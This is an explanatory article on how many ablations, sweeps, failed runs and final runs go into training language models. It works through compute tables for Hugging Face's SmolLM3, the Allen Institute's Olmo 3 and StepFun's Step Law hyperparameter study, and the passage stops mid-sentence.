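# How many training runs, experiments and choices stand behind a frontier AI model

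## What is counted: final runs, ablations, sweeps and releases

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before the training run that produces it, the developer usually trains small models to compare ideas, tests values for settings such as the learning rate, and trains some large models that the public never sees. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the run behind a named model as the last step of a long and costly exploration.

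People who discuss legal thresholds for training compute, or the cost of a frontier model, often leave out the exploration that came before the final run. Denain and Wu add that if exploration takes most of the money, a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could get the same results for a fraction of the price.

The number of training recipes researchers try also matters for theory, because it partly determines how much of the finished model their search can account for. Some writers compare this search to natural selection. Natural selection keeps the genomes that reproduce best, and each animal then learns during its lifetime. Similarly, AI researchers keep the recipes that score best, and each model then learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps to reduce its errors.

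Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compared the human genome to the code that trains a model and learning within a lifetime to the training itself, with engineers in evolution's place. His *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) listed evolution separately and suggested that its counterpart might be an automated search over a handful of settings. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope thought evolution a poor guide to AI (the "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in what AI systems can do). In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, so billions of steps of learning pass for each step of selection. Pope argued that AI developers do not waste learning on that scale, and he doubted that all the tuning behind GPT-4 used as much compute as its final run. A commenter, who like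 Pope did not count the runs, replied that the imbalance returns across the field as a whole, where each new training run is an inner learner and the outer search consists of people copying and funding whatever does best on benchmarks.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the longest stage, the model reads trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text and learns to predict the next one. At each step, the training program measures the model's error, called the loss, on a batch of text, then changes each parameter slightly to reduce that error.

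In *mid-training*, the developer continues training the model in the same way but brings in better or more specialised text, often mathematics and code, and longer documents so that the model can handle long inputs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that trains and hosts open models, gives Alibaba's Qwen3 as an example. Qwen3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text, then 5 trillion of higher quality with an emphasis on science and coding, then hundreds of billions in long sequences. Some developers call all of these stages pretraining.

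The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Three stages of *post-training* usually follow:

- In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to imitate example answers.
- In *preference optimization* it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better than the other.
- In *reinforcement learning* it writes its own answers and receives a score for each, for instance from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

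Hugging Face reproduces results for each stage of training Microsoft's small model Phi-4-Mini. The model initially solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for school students. Mid-training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised that to 30%, fine-tuning to 43.3%, preference optimization to 50% and reinforcement learning to 57.5%.

Developers usually follow this order, but not always. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the same order with a separate long-context stage after mid-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for its R1-Zero model and went straight to reinforcement learning. One base model can also lead to several releases. Olmo 3 comes in a "Think" and an "Instruct" version, and each went through all three stages of post-training. Anyone adding up compute has to count shared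 pretraining only once, as Denain and Wu do.

Gradient descent sets only the parameters. People choose the architecture, the number of parameters, how text is cut into tokens, the mixture of data and the length of training. They also choose the optimizer, the exact rule for turning measured errors into changes, and the *hyperparameters*, settings that are not learned. Hyperparameters include the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between changes. Together, these choices make up a recipe. Developers reuse parts of earlier recipes. Hugging Face notes that three generations of Meta's Llama models and three of DeepSeek's all used the same three settings for AdamW, the most common optimizer.

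### Four levels of search

*Releases*, the models that developers publish, are the level that outsiders can see. A successful design turns up in later models, often at other companies. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's first Qwen models started from Llama's architecture, and the Chinese company Moonshot started its Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's. One step in such a line is a *generation*, but the number of generations can differ a good deal depending on whether one counts every release, every new pretraining run or only changes of design.

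A *final run* is the run that directly produces a released model, including post-training. A developer's *full-scale runs* are all its runs at or near the size of a final run, including those that failed and those that produced models it decided not to release. Failed runs are hard to classify. If engineers stop a run a tenth of the way through, it was planned at full scale but used much less compute, so the safest course is to record the compute it used.

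Far more of the runs are *ablations*. Strictly, an ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part did. Developers of language models use the word for almost any test run that changes one thing in a recipe to see whether it helps, and this wider sense is the useful one for counting. The engineers keep everything else fixed and compare the result with a baseline. If the change helps, they add it to the baseline before testing the next one. This is the part of AI research that most resembles selection, because each success becomes the starting point for further variation.

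Testing ten yes-or-no changes one at a time takes eleven runs, including a baseline, while testing every combination takes 1,024. But parts of a recipe often interact, so testing changes separately can miss one that would work only alongside others. Hugging Face still advises against exhaustive searches, saying that no team has the time or compute for them.

Even eleven runs would be too expensive at full size, so engineers use *proxy runs*, which train a smaller model or use fewer tokens to predict what would happen at full scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token, but Moonshot ran some of its ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out with confidence, but a change that helps one needs a longer test before anyone should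 trust it. Loss can also be a misleading score. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to guess, but it isn't necessarily more capable.

A *sweep* is a set of runs that tries many values of one or more hyperparameters. In one demonstration, Hugging Face trained the same small model at four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.05. The highest rate ruined the run almost immediately, the lowest learned slowly, and the two in between did about equally well. A fair comparison of two optimizers needs a separate sweep for each, so answering a single question about the recipe can take a dozen runs. Most runs in a sweep are also proxy runs, so a careful count includes each only once.

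### Why many runs can use little compute

Suppose that a final run costs one unit of compute and that its developers first carried out 1,000 proxy runs, each a thousandth of its size. Together the proxy runs also cost one unit, the same as one full-scale run. They make up 99.9% of all the runs and half of the compute. Other mixtures give very different results:

| Runs besides the final run | Their share of all runs | Their compute (final run = 1) | Their share of all compute |
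|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 1/1,000 of full size | 99.9% | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 at 1/10,000 of full size | 99.9% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 at full size | 67% | 2 | 67% |

The sizes in the first two rows are realistic. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, according to a passage in its GPT-4 report that Pope quotes.

A run is therefore a poor unit of cost, and runs differ in length even within one project. On one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a pretraining ablation at Hugging Face took about a day and a half, and an early fine-tuning test took between 30 and 90 minutes. The number of runs is still the better starting point for estimating how many candidates a search tried, but estimating what the search cost, or checking whether Pope's guess about GPT-4 was right, requires knowing how much compute was used.

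*Experiment compute* is all the computing a developer uses to build models, except the final runs: ablations, sweeps, failed runs and unreleased models. *Research-and-development compute* adds the final runs but excludes the computing that serves customers. Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, is harder to classify. Denain and Wu count the cost of generating it separately from the final run. A developer's own figures may omit it, which can considerably change the final runs' share of the total.

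### Operations, GPU-hours and dollars

The basic unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek's first large model had 67 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 67 billion × 2 trillion, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

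Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the parameter count in the rule should include only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its active parameters give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion would make the estimate 18 times too high.

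Developers more often report *GPU-hours*, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. A GPU-hour on a new chip buys more arithmetic than one on an old chip, so these figures are comparable only between chips of the same type. The chips also never reach their advertised speed, since they spend time moving data and waiting for each other. *Utilization* is the fraction of the peak that training achieves. Denain and Wu convert between the units as follows:

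GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

For pretraining, they assume a utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Under those assumptions, the 8 × 10²³ FLOP of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model would take roughly 650,000 to 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $1 million to $4.5 million, a nearly fivefold range for the same amount of computation. Utilization is even lower in reinforcement learning, because much of the time goes to generating answers.

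Utilization also affects the comparison between experiments and final runs. Engineers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final run, whereas experiments lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Denain and Wu warn that equal spending can therefore buy unequal amounts of computation. If a company spent the same sum on each, and utilization was 30% for the final run and 15% for the experiments, the experiments would account for half of the money but only a third of the FLOP.

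### A bit of selection

Unlike these units, the bit, borrowed from information theory, can measure how much a choice narrows the candidates. A *bit of selection* is one halving of the number of candidates. If a team has eight recipes and no prior reason to prefer any of them, picking one halves the number three times, from eight to four to two to one, so the choice supplies three bits, or log₂ 8. In general, picking one of N equally likely candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits, and fewer if the test that ranks them is noisy.

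## SmolLM3: more than 100 test runs around one training run

SmolLM3 is a language model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, which Hugging Face released in July 2025. It is far from the frontier, but few developers publish as much about their training as Hugging Face did for this model. Its training guide compares the compute used for experiments with the compute used for the main run. It also describes many of the experiments, and a false start that wasted a trillion tokens of training.

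### The compute table

The main run trained the model on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 Nvidia H100 chips. Hugging Face gives this breakdown of the compute for pretraining:

| Phase | Chips | Days | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 | 63% |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 | 16% |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 | 11% |
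| Restart and debugging | 384 and 192 | 3 and 4 | 46,080 | 11% |
| Total | | | 437,760 | 100% |

The three rows below the main run are experiment compute. They total 161,280 GPU-hours, which is 58% of the main run and 37% of the total compute. The 37% is the figure to compare with other developers, since it is a share of all research-and-development compute.

Each entry is chips × days × 24, so the table shows how long Hugging Face occupied the chips, rounded to whole days, and not how much computation they did. Two entries differ from what the company wrote elsewhere. The text beside the table gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations instead of 15, which would raise experiments to 40% of the total. The company's release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), gives 24 days for the main run instead of 30. The table includes downtime, which probably explains the difference. With both changes, experiments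 would make up 45% of the total.

The table leaves out post-training and the compute used to generate synthetic data. Hugging Face used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write many of the answers that SmolLM3 learned from after pretraining. These omissions probably affect the number of runs more than the total compute. Early fine-tuning tests used only 4 to 12 GPU-hours each, so a thousand of them would have added less than 3% to the total.

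### What a test run costs

Hugging Face used two main setups for its ablations. In the smaller one, it trained a model with about 1 billion parameters and the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on 45 billion tokens. Each chip processed 42,000 tokens per second, so a run took about 300 GPU-hours. In the larger one, it trained the actual 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. At the main run's speed of roughly 14,000 tokens per second per chip, a run would take about 2,000 GPU-hours.

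A small test used about 1/900 as many GPU-hours as the main run, and a large one used about 1/140. The fractions are somewhat larger in FLOP, about 1/600 and 1/110, partly because the main run's GPU-hours include downtime.

Hugging Face used another method to test data intended for late in training. It took a copy of the model from the main run after about 7 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with 40% of the text from the existing mixture and 60% from the dataset under test. Such a test takes about 1,000 GPU-hours, because it reuses the first 7 trillion tokens of training from the main run.

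Hugging Face says it ran "over 100 ablations" while developing SmolLM3. The two ablation rows of the table total 115,200 GPU-hours, enough for only 58 runs of the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, so many of the ablations must have been smaller or shorter. For example, 30 of those 3-billion-parameter runs, 45 runs on 50 billion tokens and 30 small runs would make 105 runs and use about 114,000 GPU-hours. Whatever the actual mix, the average ablation can't have used more than about 1,150 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the main run.

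### Keep it if it helps

Hugging Face's rule was never to change the recipe without a test. It followed the usual loop of testing one change at a time and building each success into the next baseline. The first baseline was the architecture of SmolLM2, the company's previous model, enlarged from 1.7 billion parameters to match the layout of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Hugging Face kept a change if it improved the model, or if it made the model more efficient or more stable without making it noticeably worse.

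The order of the changes matters because each one is tested on top of the ones before it. Hugging Face began with the changes that other developers had used most.

Hugging Face could adopt a change even if it didn't raise any score, as it did with grouped-query attention. A language model uses many parallel "heads" to process earlier text, and it normally stores separate information about every earlier token for each head. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share what they store, which saves memory when people use the model. Hugging Face compared six versions of its small model, from no sharing to all 32 heads sharing one set. The two with the most sharing did clearly worse, and the others roughly matched the original. The company adopted a moderate amount of sharing, which reduced the memory SmolLM3 needs but didn't make it more capable.

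Earlier research had recommended that computer code make up 25% of the training data, on the grounds that code also improves reasoning in ordinary language. When Hugging Face tried that share, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly, so it rejected the change. With 10% code, the English scores were no better than with none, but the company kept 10% because it wanted a model that could program.

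Some tests only confirmed what the team already believed. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter model on five mixes of its two main collections of English web pages, with ratios from 20/80 to 80/20. An equal split or 60/40 worked best, as it had for SmolLM2. Five runs of that size take about 10,000 GPU-hours, a seventh of the pretraining ablation budget. Checking the ratio on a larger model was reasonable, but it didn't change the recipe. The number of ablations is therefore much larger than the number of improvements they produced.

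### The restart after a trillion tokens

The main run needed three launches. Within hours of the first, training slowed sharply. The shared storage could not hold the whole 24-terabyte dataset and kept dropping parts of it, and the program that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The index caused only small slowdowns in a run planned for 32,000 steps but severe ones in a run planned for 3 million, and no ablation had been long enough to show the problem.

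The second launch went smoothly for two days. Then, at around 1 trillion tokens, Hugging Face compared SmolLM3's benchmark scores with SmolLM2's at the same point in training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, despite having nearly twice as many parameters and better data. Its loss was still falling and looked normal.

The cause was a mistake in setting the model's starting parameters, which are random. SmolLM3 was too big to train on a single chip, so the software split each layer across a pair of chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. Each chip should have drawn its own random numbers, but both chips in a pair used the same random seed, so the two parts of each layer started out correlated. The model could still learn, but less efficiently.

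The bug had not appeared in the small ablations because a 1-billion-parameter model fits on one chip and needs no splitting. The 3-billion-parameter ablations and their baseline both had the bug. An ablation measures the difference between two runs, so a fault that slows both by a similar amount largely cancels out. The comparison with SmolLM2 exposed the problem because Hugging Face had trained that model without splitting.

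By then the team had tested nearly everything else that differed between the two models. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the splitting, saw that the split version did worse, and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. It then restarted training from scratch because the faulty run seemed likely to end up only about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

The abandoned run used about 20,000 GPU-hours to train on a trillion tokens. SmolLM3 needed at least two runs planned at full scale, but the abandoned one used only an eleventh of a full run's compute.

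The bug may also have led Hugging Face to reject a better optimizer. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, two newer optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than AdamW, although Muon needed careful tuning. On the 3-billion-parameter model, both failed more often, and the company went back to AdamW. It later suspected that the parallelism bug had caused some of those failures but never confirmed this. Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which is hundreds of times larger, so the optimizer can work at scale.

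### Which small results carry over

Muon's record fits Hugging Face's warning about changes that help a small model. The company expects findings about architecture to hold for other datasets, so it tested architecture changes on a simple mixture of English, mathematics and code. Findings about data depend more on the size of the model, so Hugging Face ran its main data tests on the full 3-billion-parameter model. A very small model, for instance, may not have the capacity to learn many languages, while a larger one can learn them without getting worse at anything else.

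The learning rate that works fastest in a short run may not be the best for a long one. For SmolLM3, a rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 over 100 billion tokens. The company chose the lower rate because it judged that training at the higher one was more likely to become unstable over 11 trillion.

Hugging Face also cites the Chinese company MiniMax, which had tested on smaller models a form of attention that needs less compute. The results looked promising on the benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale the models were weak at multi-step reasoning, and MiniMax returned to ordinary attention for its M2 model. These examples come from experience and don't measure how often small runs correctly predict large ones.

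### The objection to changing one thing at a time

Hugging Face changed one thing at a time because if a team changes two things and the model improves, nobody knows which one helped. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some readers of the guide thought this was poor experimental design. One pointed out that statisticians have had better methods for almost a century. In a *factorial* experiment, researchers vary several things at once in a planned pattern, which also shows whether the changes affect one another. Another reader suggested Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model of the results so far picks the next combination to try. A third replied that nobody could afford enough runs for that.

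*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a factorial design to test five changes to small language models, including Muon. The study selected a balanced set of 16 of the 32 possible combinations and trained each one twice, for 32 runs in all. In such a design, each change is present in half of the runs and absent from the other half, so every run contributes to every comparison. Measuring the five effects one at a time with the same precision would take 16 runs of the baseline and 16 of each variant, or 96 in all. But because half of the combinations are missing, the results cannot separate some effects from others.

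The largest gains in that study mostly added up, which is encouraging for Hugging Face's method, though smaller interactions also appeared and held up when the runs were repeated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measured how much compute various improvements save over an older type of network, is less reassuring. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the improvements together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9.

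Hugging Face's loop avoids part of this error because it tests each change on top of those already accepted, so the measured gain excludes any overlap with them. But the loop can miss good combinations, and it can keep a change that a later one has made useless. To find such changes, the guide suggests removing each accepted change from the finished recipe in turn, if the budget allows. The team also tested a few of its changes together on the small model and found no harm.

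Those tests used short texts, but some interactions appear only with long ones. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that differed in a few design features, all of which well-known models had used. They then extended the models to handle long documents. One feature was sliding-window attention, in which some layers look back only over recent text. On its own, it lowered the score on a long-document benchmark by 1.1 points. In models that also used grouped-query attention, it lowered the score by 9 points on average. The loss on short texts was a poor predictor of this drop.

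SmolLM3 has two of the features that Bertsch and colleagues found harmful to performance on long documents: grouped-query attention and pretraining on short stretches of text. Its long-document scores were still competitive with those of similar models. Hugging Face left out a third such feature, a normalization step called QK-norm, without running an ablation, because it had read another team's finding that QK-norm hurts performance on long texts.

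Checking such combinations directly takes a lot of compute. Bertsch and colleagues used more than 170,000 GPU-hours, mostly to study four design choices. If their chips were comparable to Hugging Face's, that is more compute than all of SmolLM3's pretraining experiments used, including the restart.

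## Olmo 3: experiment compute measured stage by stage

Bertsch and colleagues carried out that study while developing the long-document recipe for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. The whole project involved far more experimentation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the project's compute to estimate its environmental impact. Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, of which 1.49 million went to final runs. The other 6.85 million went to experiments, which the paper calls development. Experiments made up 82.2% of the total, or 4.6 GPU-hours for each GPU-hour of final runs.

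The final runs cover the Think and Instruct versions at two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. By stage, the hours divide as follows:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Experiments | Experiments' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
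| Preference optimization | 67,000 | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 503,000 | 36,000 | 467,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 830,000 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

The mid-training row includes the stage that prepares the model for long documents. Reinforcement learning has two rows because the institute used separate groups of chips to generate answers and to update the model. The chips that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers, so they did much less computation per hour than chips in pretraining. This hardly affects the experiments' share of the total, which is still 80.9% when measured by the chips' electricity use instead of their hours.

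Excluding post-training, experiments took 37% of SmolLM3's compute and 79.5% of Olmo 3's. Relative to its final runs, the Allen Institute therefore used almost seven times as much experiment compute as Hugging Face did. Part of the gap may come from Hugging Face's rougher record-keeping, but most of it is probably real.

### Why the short stages have the highest shares

Suppose that developers carry out n test runs for a stage, and that each uses on average a fraction f of the compute of the final run. Then

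experiments' share = nf ÷ (1 + nf)

The final pretraining run of the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.05 million GPU-hours, so tests for that stage had to be much smaller. If each test used a hundredth of the compute of the final runs, about 217 tests would account for the 68.5% of pretraining compute that went to experiments. Preference optimization for the 32-billion-parameter Think model took only 661 GPU-hours, which is less than an hour on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Researchers can test a stage that short at full length, and 34 full-length tests would be enough to bring experiments to 97% of its compute.

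A high share therefore doesn't mean that a stage's experiments used much compute. Preference optimization accounts for 1% of the experiment compute behind Olmo 3, and fine-tuning for 4%. Pretraining has the lowest share in the table but accounts for 41%, followed by mid-training with 35% and reinforcement learning with 19%.

Experiments take a high share of reinforcement learning compute for a different reason, which is that the tests are hard to shorten. The final runs also use a fair amount of compute, because the Think models repeatedly generate answers that average more than 10,000 tokens. *Olmo 3*, the technical report, says the developers tested individual datasets by watching results over the first 500 to 1,000 steps of training. The final run for the first 32-billion-parameter Think model lasted 750 steps, so the tests could use a smaller model but not a much shorter run. The developers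 also say that the compute required kept them from testing the full range of datasets and algorithms. Their search was therefore fairly thin, even though experiments took more than 90% of this stage's compute.

### How many runs the developers report

Neither Morrison and colleagues nor the technical report gives a total number of runs for Olmo 3. The most detailed counts are for mid-training. To test a dataset, the developers took a partly trained model and trained it on 10 billion more tokens, half from the new dataset and half from web pages. They compared it with a model that had received only web pages. For mathematics, they considered 25 data sources, did 80 of these short runs and kept five sources.

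Datasets that did well went into a candidate mixture of 100 billion tokens, the full length of the stage. The developers ran five main rounds of such tests. They also describe at least four other full-length runs. Two used deliberately lopsided mixtures, one left out instructions and worked reasoning, and one kept benchmark questions that had been removed from the real mixture.

Together, the 80 short runs and nine full-length ones processed up to 17 times as much text as one final mid-training run. If they all used the 7-billion-parameter model, they took about 80,000 GPU-hours. That is only 3% of the experiment compute in the mid-training row, so the published counts cover only a small part of the search. The rest is enough for more than 480 full-length mid-training runs of that model. Some of it went to tests of data for code, reasoning and general knowledge, some to work on long documents,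 and some probably to the swarms of tiny proxy models that helped set the pretraining mixture.

For other stages *Olmo 3* gives only scattered numbers:

- The developers used five preliminary pretraining runs to find out which benchmarks were too noisy to guide decisions.
- They tried four learning rates when fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model.
- They put together nine candidate mixtures of data for preference optimization, in addition to their earlier tests of single subjects.

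Some of the compute went to work other than comparing recipes. The final reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took about 15 days. The developers later repeated it in six days with faster software and got similar results. Evaluation also took between 10% and 20% of their compute while they were working out the post-training recipe on the smaller model. Reasoning models take a lot of compute to test because their answers are long.

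### The 56-day timeline

Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. Pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage took 47 days, the first nine and a half on only half of the chips. Post-training took the other nine days: about two for fine-tuning, five for reinforcement learning, and most of the rest for preference optimization, which an unstable cluster delayed.

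At $2 per GPU-hour, 56 days on the cluster would cost $2.75 million. All 8.34 million GPU-hours would cost $16.7 million and would have taken the same cluster 339 days, so the timeline covers only about a sixth of the project's compute. It excludes most of the search because the developers worked out the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one.

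Even those 56 days included some experiments. For fine-tuning, the developers trained four copies of the model in parallel at different learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. They then merged two of the copies by averaging their parameters, and Morrison and colleagues count both as final runs.

### What the total leaves out, and what it blurs

The 8.34 million GPU-hours exclude synthetic data. The institute used another 4.9 million hours on AMD's MI250X chips to generate training examples and filter out problems that were too easy. Each chip contains two processors, which Morrison and colleagues count separately. Each processor draws about a third as much power as an H100, so energy is a better basis for comparison than hours. Generating data took about 2.0 gigawatt-hours, including the servers and cooling, which is slightly more than all the final runs combined. Adding it to the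 total lowers the final runs' share of the energy from 19% to 16%.

The two model sizes share their experiments, so the experiments' share of compute can't be measured separately for each. If the institute had run all the same experiments but trained only the smaller model, that share would have been 96%, compared with 85% if it had trained only the larger one. The 96% figure is so high because the smaller model's final runs took just 261,000 GPU-hours, while much of the experimentation would have been necessary in any case.

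The line between experiments and final runs is also a little arbitrary. The final mid-training stage of the larger model consisted of two runs that used the data in different orders, and the developers merged them, as they did the two copies in fine-tuning. Counting one run from each pair as an experiment would raise the experiments' overall share by only 0.3 percentage points.

The entry for the larger Think model's reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because it lists 96,000 GPU-hours, more than three times what the five-day run could have used on its 224 chips. After the first release, the developers continued the run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1, so the entry probably includes at least part of that extra training.

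### The 2025 study of earlier models

The institute had published a similar count a year earlier. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, covered its previous OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. This study does give the number of development runs:

| Models under development | Runs | GPU-hours | Average per run |
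|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 20 | 29,000 | 1,450 |
| 1 billion | 227 | 164,000 | 720 |
| 7 billion | 375 | 269,000 | 720 |
| 13 billion | 156 | 191,000 | 1,220 |
| Mixture of experts, 1 billion active | 35 | 27,000 | 770 |
| Total | 813 | 680,000 | 840 |

An experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model used about 0.5 megawatt-hours of energy on average. The final run of OLMo 2 7B used 157 megawatt-hours, about 300 times as much. SmolLM3's ablations were similarly small, averaging no more than 0.4% of the size of its main run.

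If the experiments for Olmo 3 also averaged 840 GPU-hours, there were about 8,000 of them. That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because the true count depends on the mix of small and large runs, which nobody has published. A run with one of the tiny proxy models takes roughly one GPU-hour, while a full-length mid-training run of the 7-billion-parameter model takes nearly 5,000.

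The two studies report the first one's finding differently. According to the 2025 abstract, development had about 50% of the impact of training the final models, which would make it a third of the total. In the 2026 paper, Morrison and colleagues describe the earlier finding as about 50% of total compute, and in another passage as roughly equal to the compute for the final models.

The 2025 tables support the abstract. Development used 459 megawatt-hours, which is 50% of the 913 used by the final runs and 33% of the combined total. Development's share of GPU-hours was higher, at 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million), partly because the chips drew less power on average during experiments.

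In 2025, however, Morrison and colleagues counted as final runs six models that the institute had trained for internal experiments and never released. These models used 84 megawatt-hours, or roughly 110,000 GPU-hours at normal pretraining power. Counting them as experiments, as the definitions used here require, raises the experiments' share to about 40% of the energy and 48% of the GPU-hours. The 2026 figure of 50% is therefore roughly right under a stricter definition, but it misreports the earlier study's finding.

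The increase was large whichever definition one uses. The institute ran 4.6 hours of experiments for each hour of final run on Olmo 3, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 hours on its earlier models.

### Do more stages explain the increase?

Morrison and colleagues (2026) attribute the increase directly to the added stages. Each stage has its own data, hyperparameters and design decisions to test. By their count, pretraining alone takes one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 needed at least six.

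Their own measurements only partly support this explanation. Excluding all of post-training (fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning) lowers the experiment share only from 82.2% to 79.5%. The share for pretraining alone is 68.5%, well above the 41% to 48% for the whole earlier project. The 2025 count already included experiments with mid-training recipes, so mid-training was not new.

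For pretraining and mid-training, which both studies cover, experiment compute rose from 0.7 or 0.8 million GPU-hours to 5.2 million. Compute for final runs rose much less, from about 0.9 or 1 million to 1.35 million. Most of the increase in experiments' share of compute therefore came from heavier experimentation in stages the institute already had.

The new stages may still have caused some of that experimentation. The developers added instructions and worked reasoning to the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. They also fine-tuned the models from their full-length mid-training tests to check that the gains would last. A decision about reinforcement learning can therefore lead to experiments in mid-training, and the measurements do not separate these from other mid-training experiments. But the institute could also have searched more thoroughly because it had more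 chips, staff or candidate datasets. Two projects are too few to determine which explanation is right.

Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu's similar estimates for three companies as support for their own figure. They expect the share to keep rising as developers add stages and begin to automate experiments. A new stage raises the overall share if its own share is above the current average of 82%, and every post-training stage of Olmo 3 is above 91%. More stages like these would raise the overall share, but never above the highest share of any single stage.

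The forecast also assumes that final runs stay small compared with the tests, which may not hold for reinforcement learning. The 21 extra days that produced Olmo 3.1 took about 113,000 GPU-hours, four times as much as the original five-day run. The developers were continuing their best existing run, so they needed no new search, and they stopped for lack of compute while the model was still improving. If other developers lengthen their final runs similarly, experiments' share of compute could fall even if they run more experiments. With five times as much compute in its final runs and no additional experiments, Olmo 3's share would have been 48%.

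## Step Law: 3,700 models trained to set two hyperparameters

Most of the ablations behind SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 were run to choose between ways of building a model. Developers also train small models to measure a trend, then use it to set up a large one. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this for the learning rate and the batch size. The team, mostly from the Chinese AI company StepFun, trained 3,700 language models from scratch and derived from them a pair of formulas it called the Step Law. The work took nearly 1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips and about 100 trillion tokens, nine times as many as SmolLM3's main run. The average run used about 270 GPU-hours and 27 billion tokens.

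### The grid search and the formulas

A grid search tries every combination of a few values of each hyperparameter. For each setting of model size and amount of data, Li and colleagues planned to test eight learning rates between 0.0007 and 0.0078 and eight batch sizes between 33,000 and 4.2 million tokens. That makes 64 runs per setting, although the largest setting received 120.

The study lists 18 such settings for dense models, with 215 million to 1.07 billion parameters and 4 billion to 100 billion tokens, and another 16 for mixture-of-experts models. At 64 runs each, these would account for about 2,200 of the 3,700 runs. Much of the rest probably went to checks on models of different shapes and on other data mixtures.

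In each setting, the loss formed a bowl with a nearly flat bottom. The researchers located the lowest point of each bowl for the dense models and fitted two formulas to those points:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by 39%. Doubling the data raises the best learning rate by 24% and the best batch size by 49%.

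For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give:

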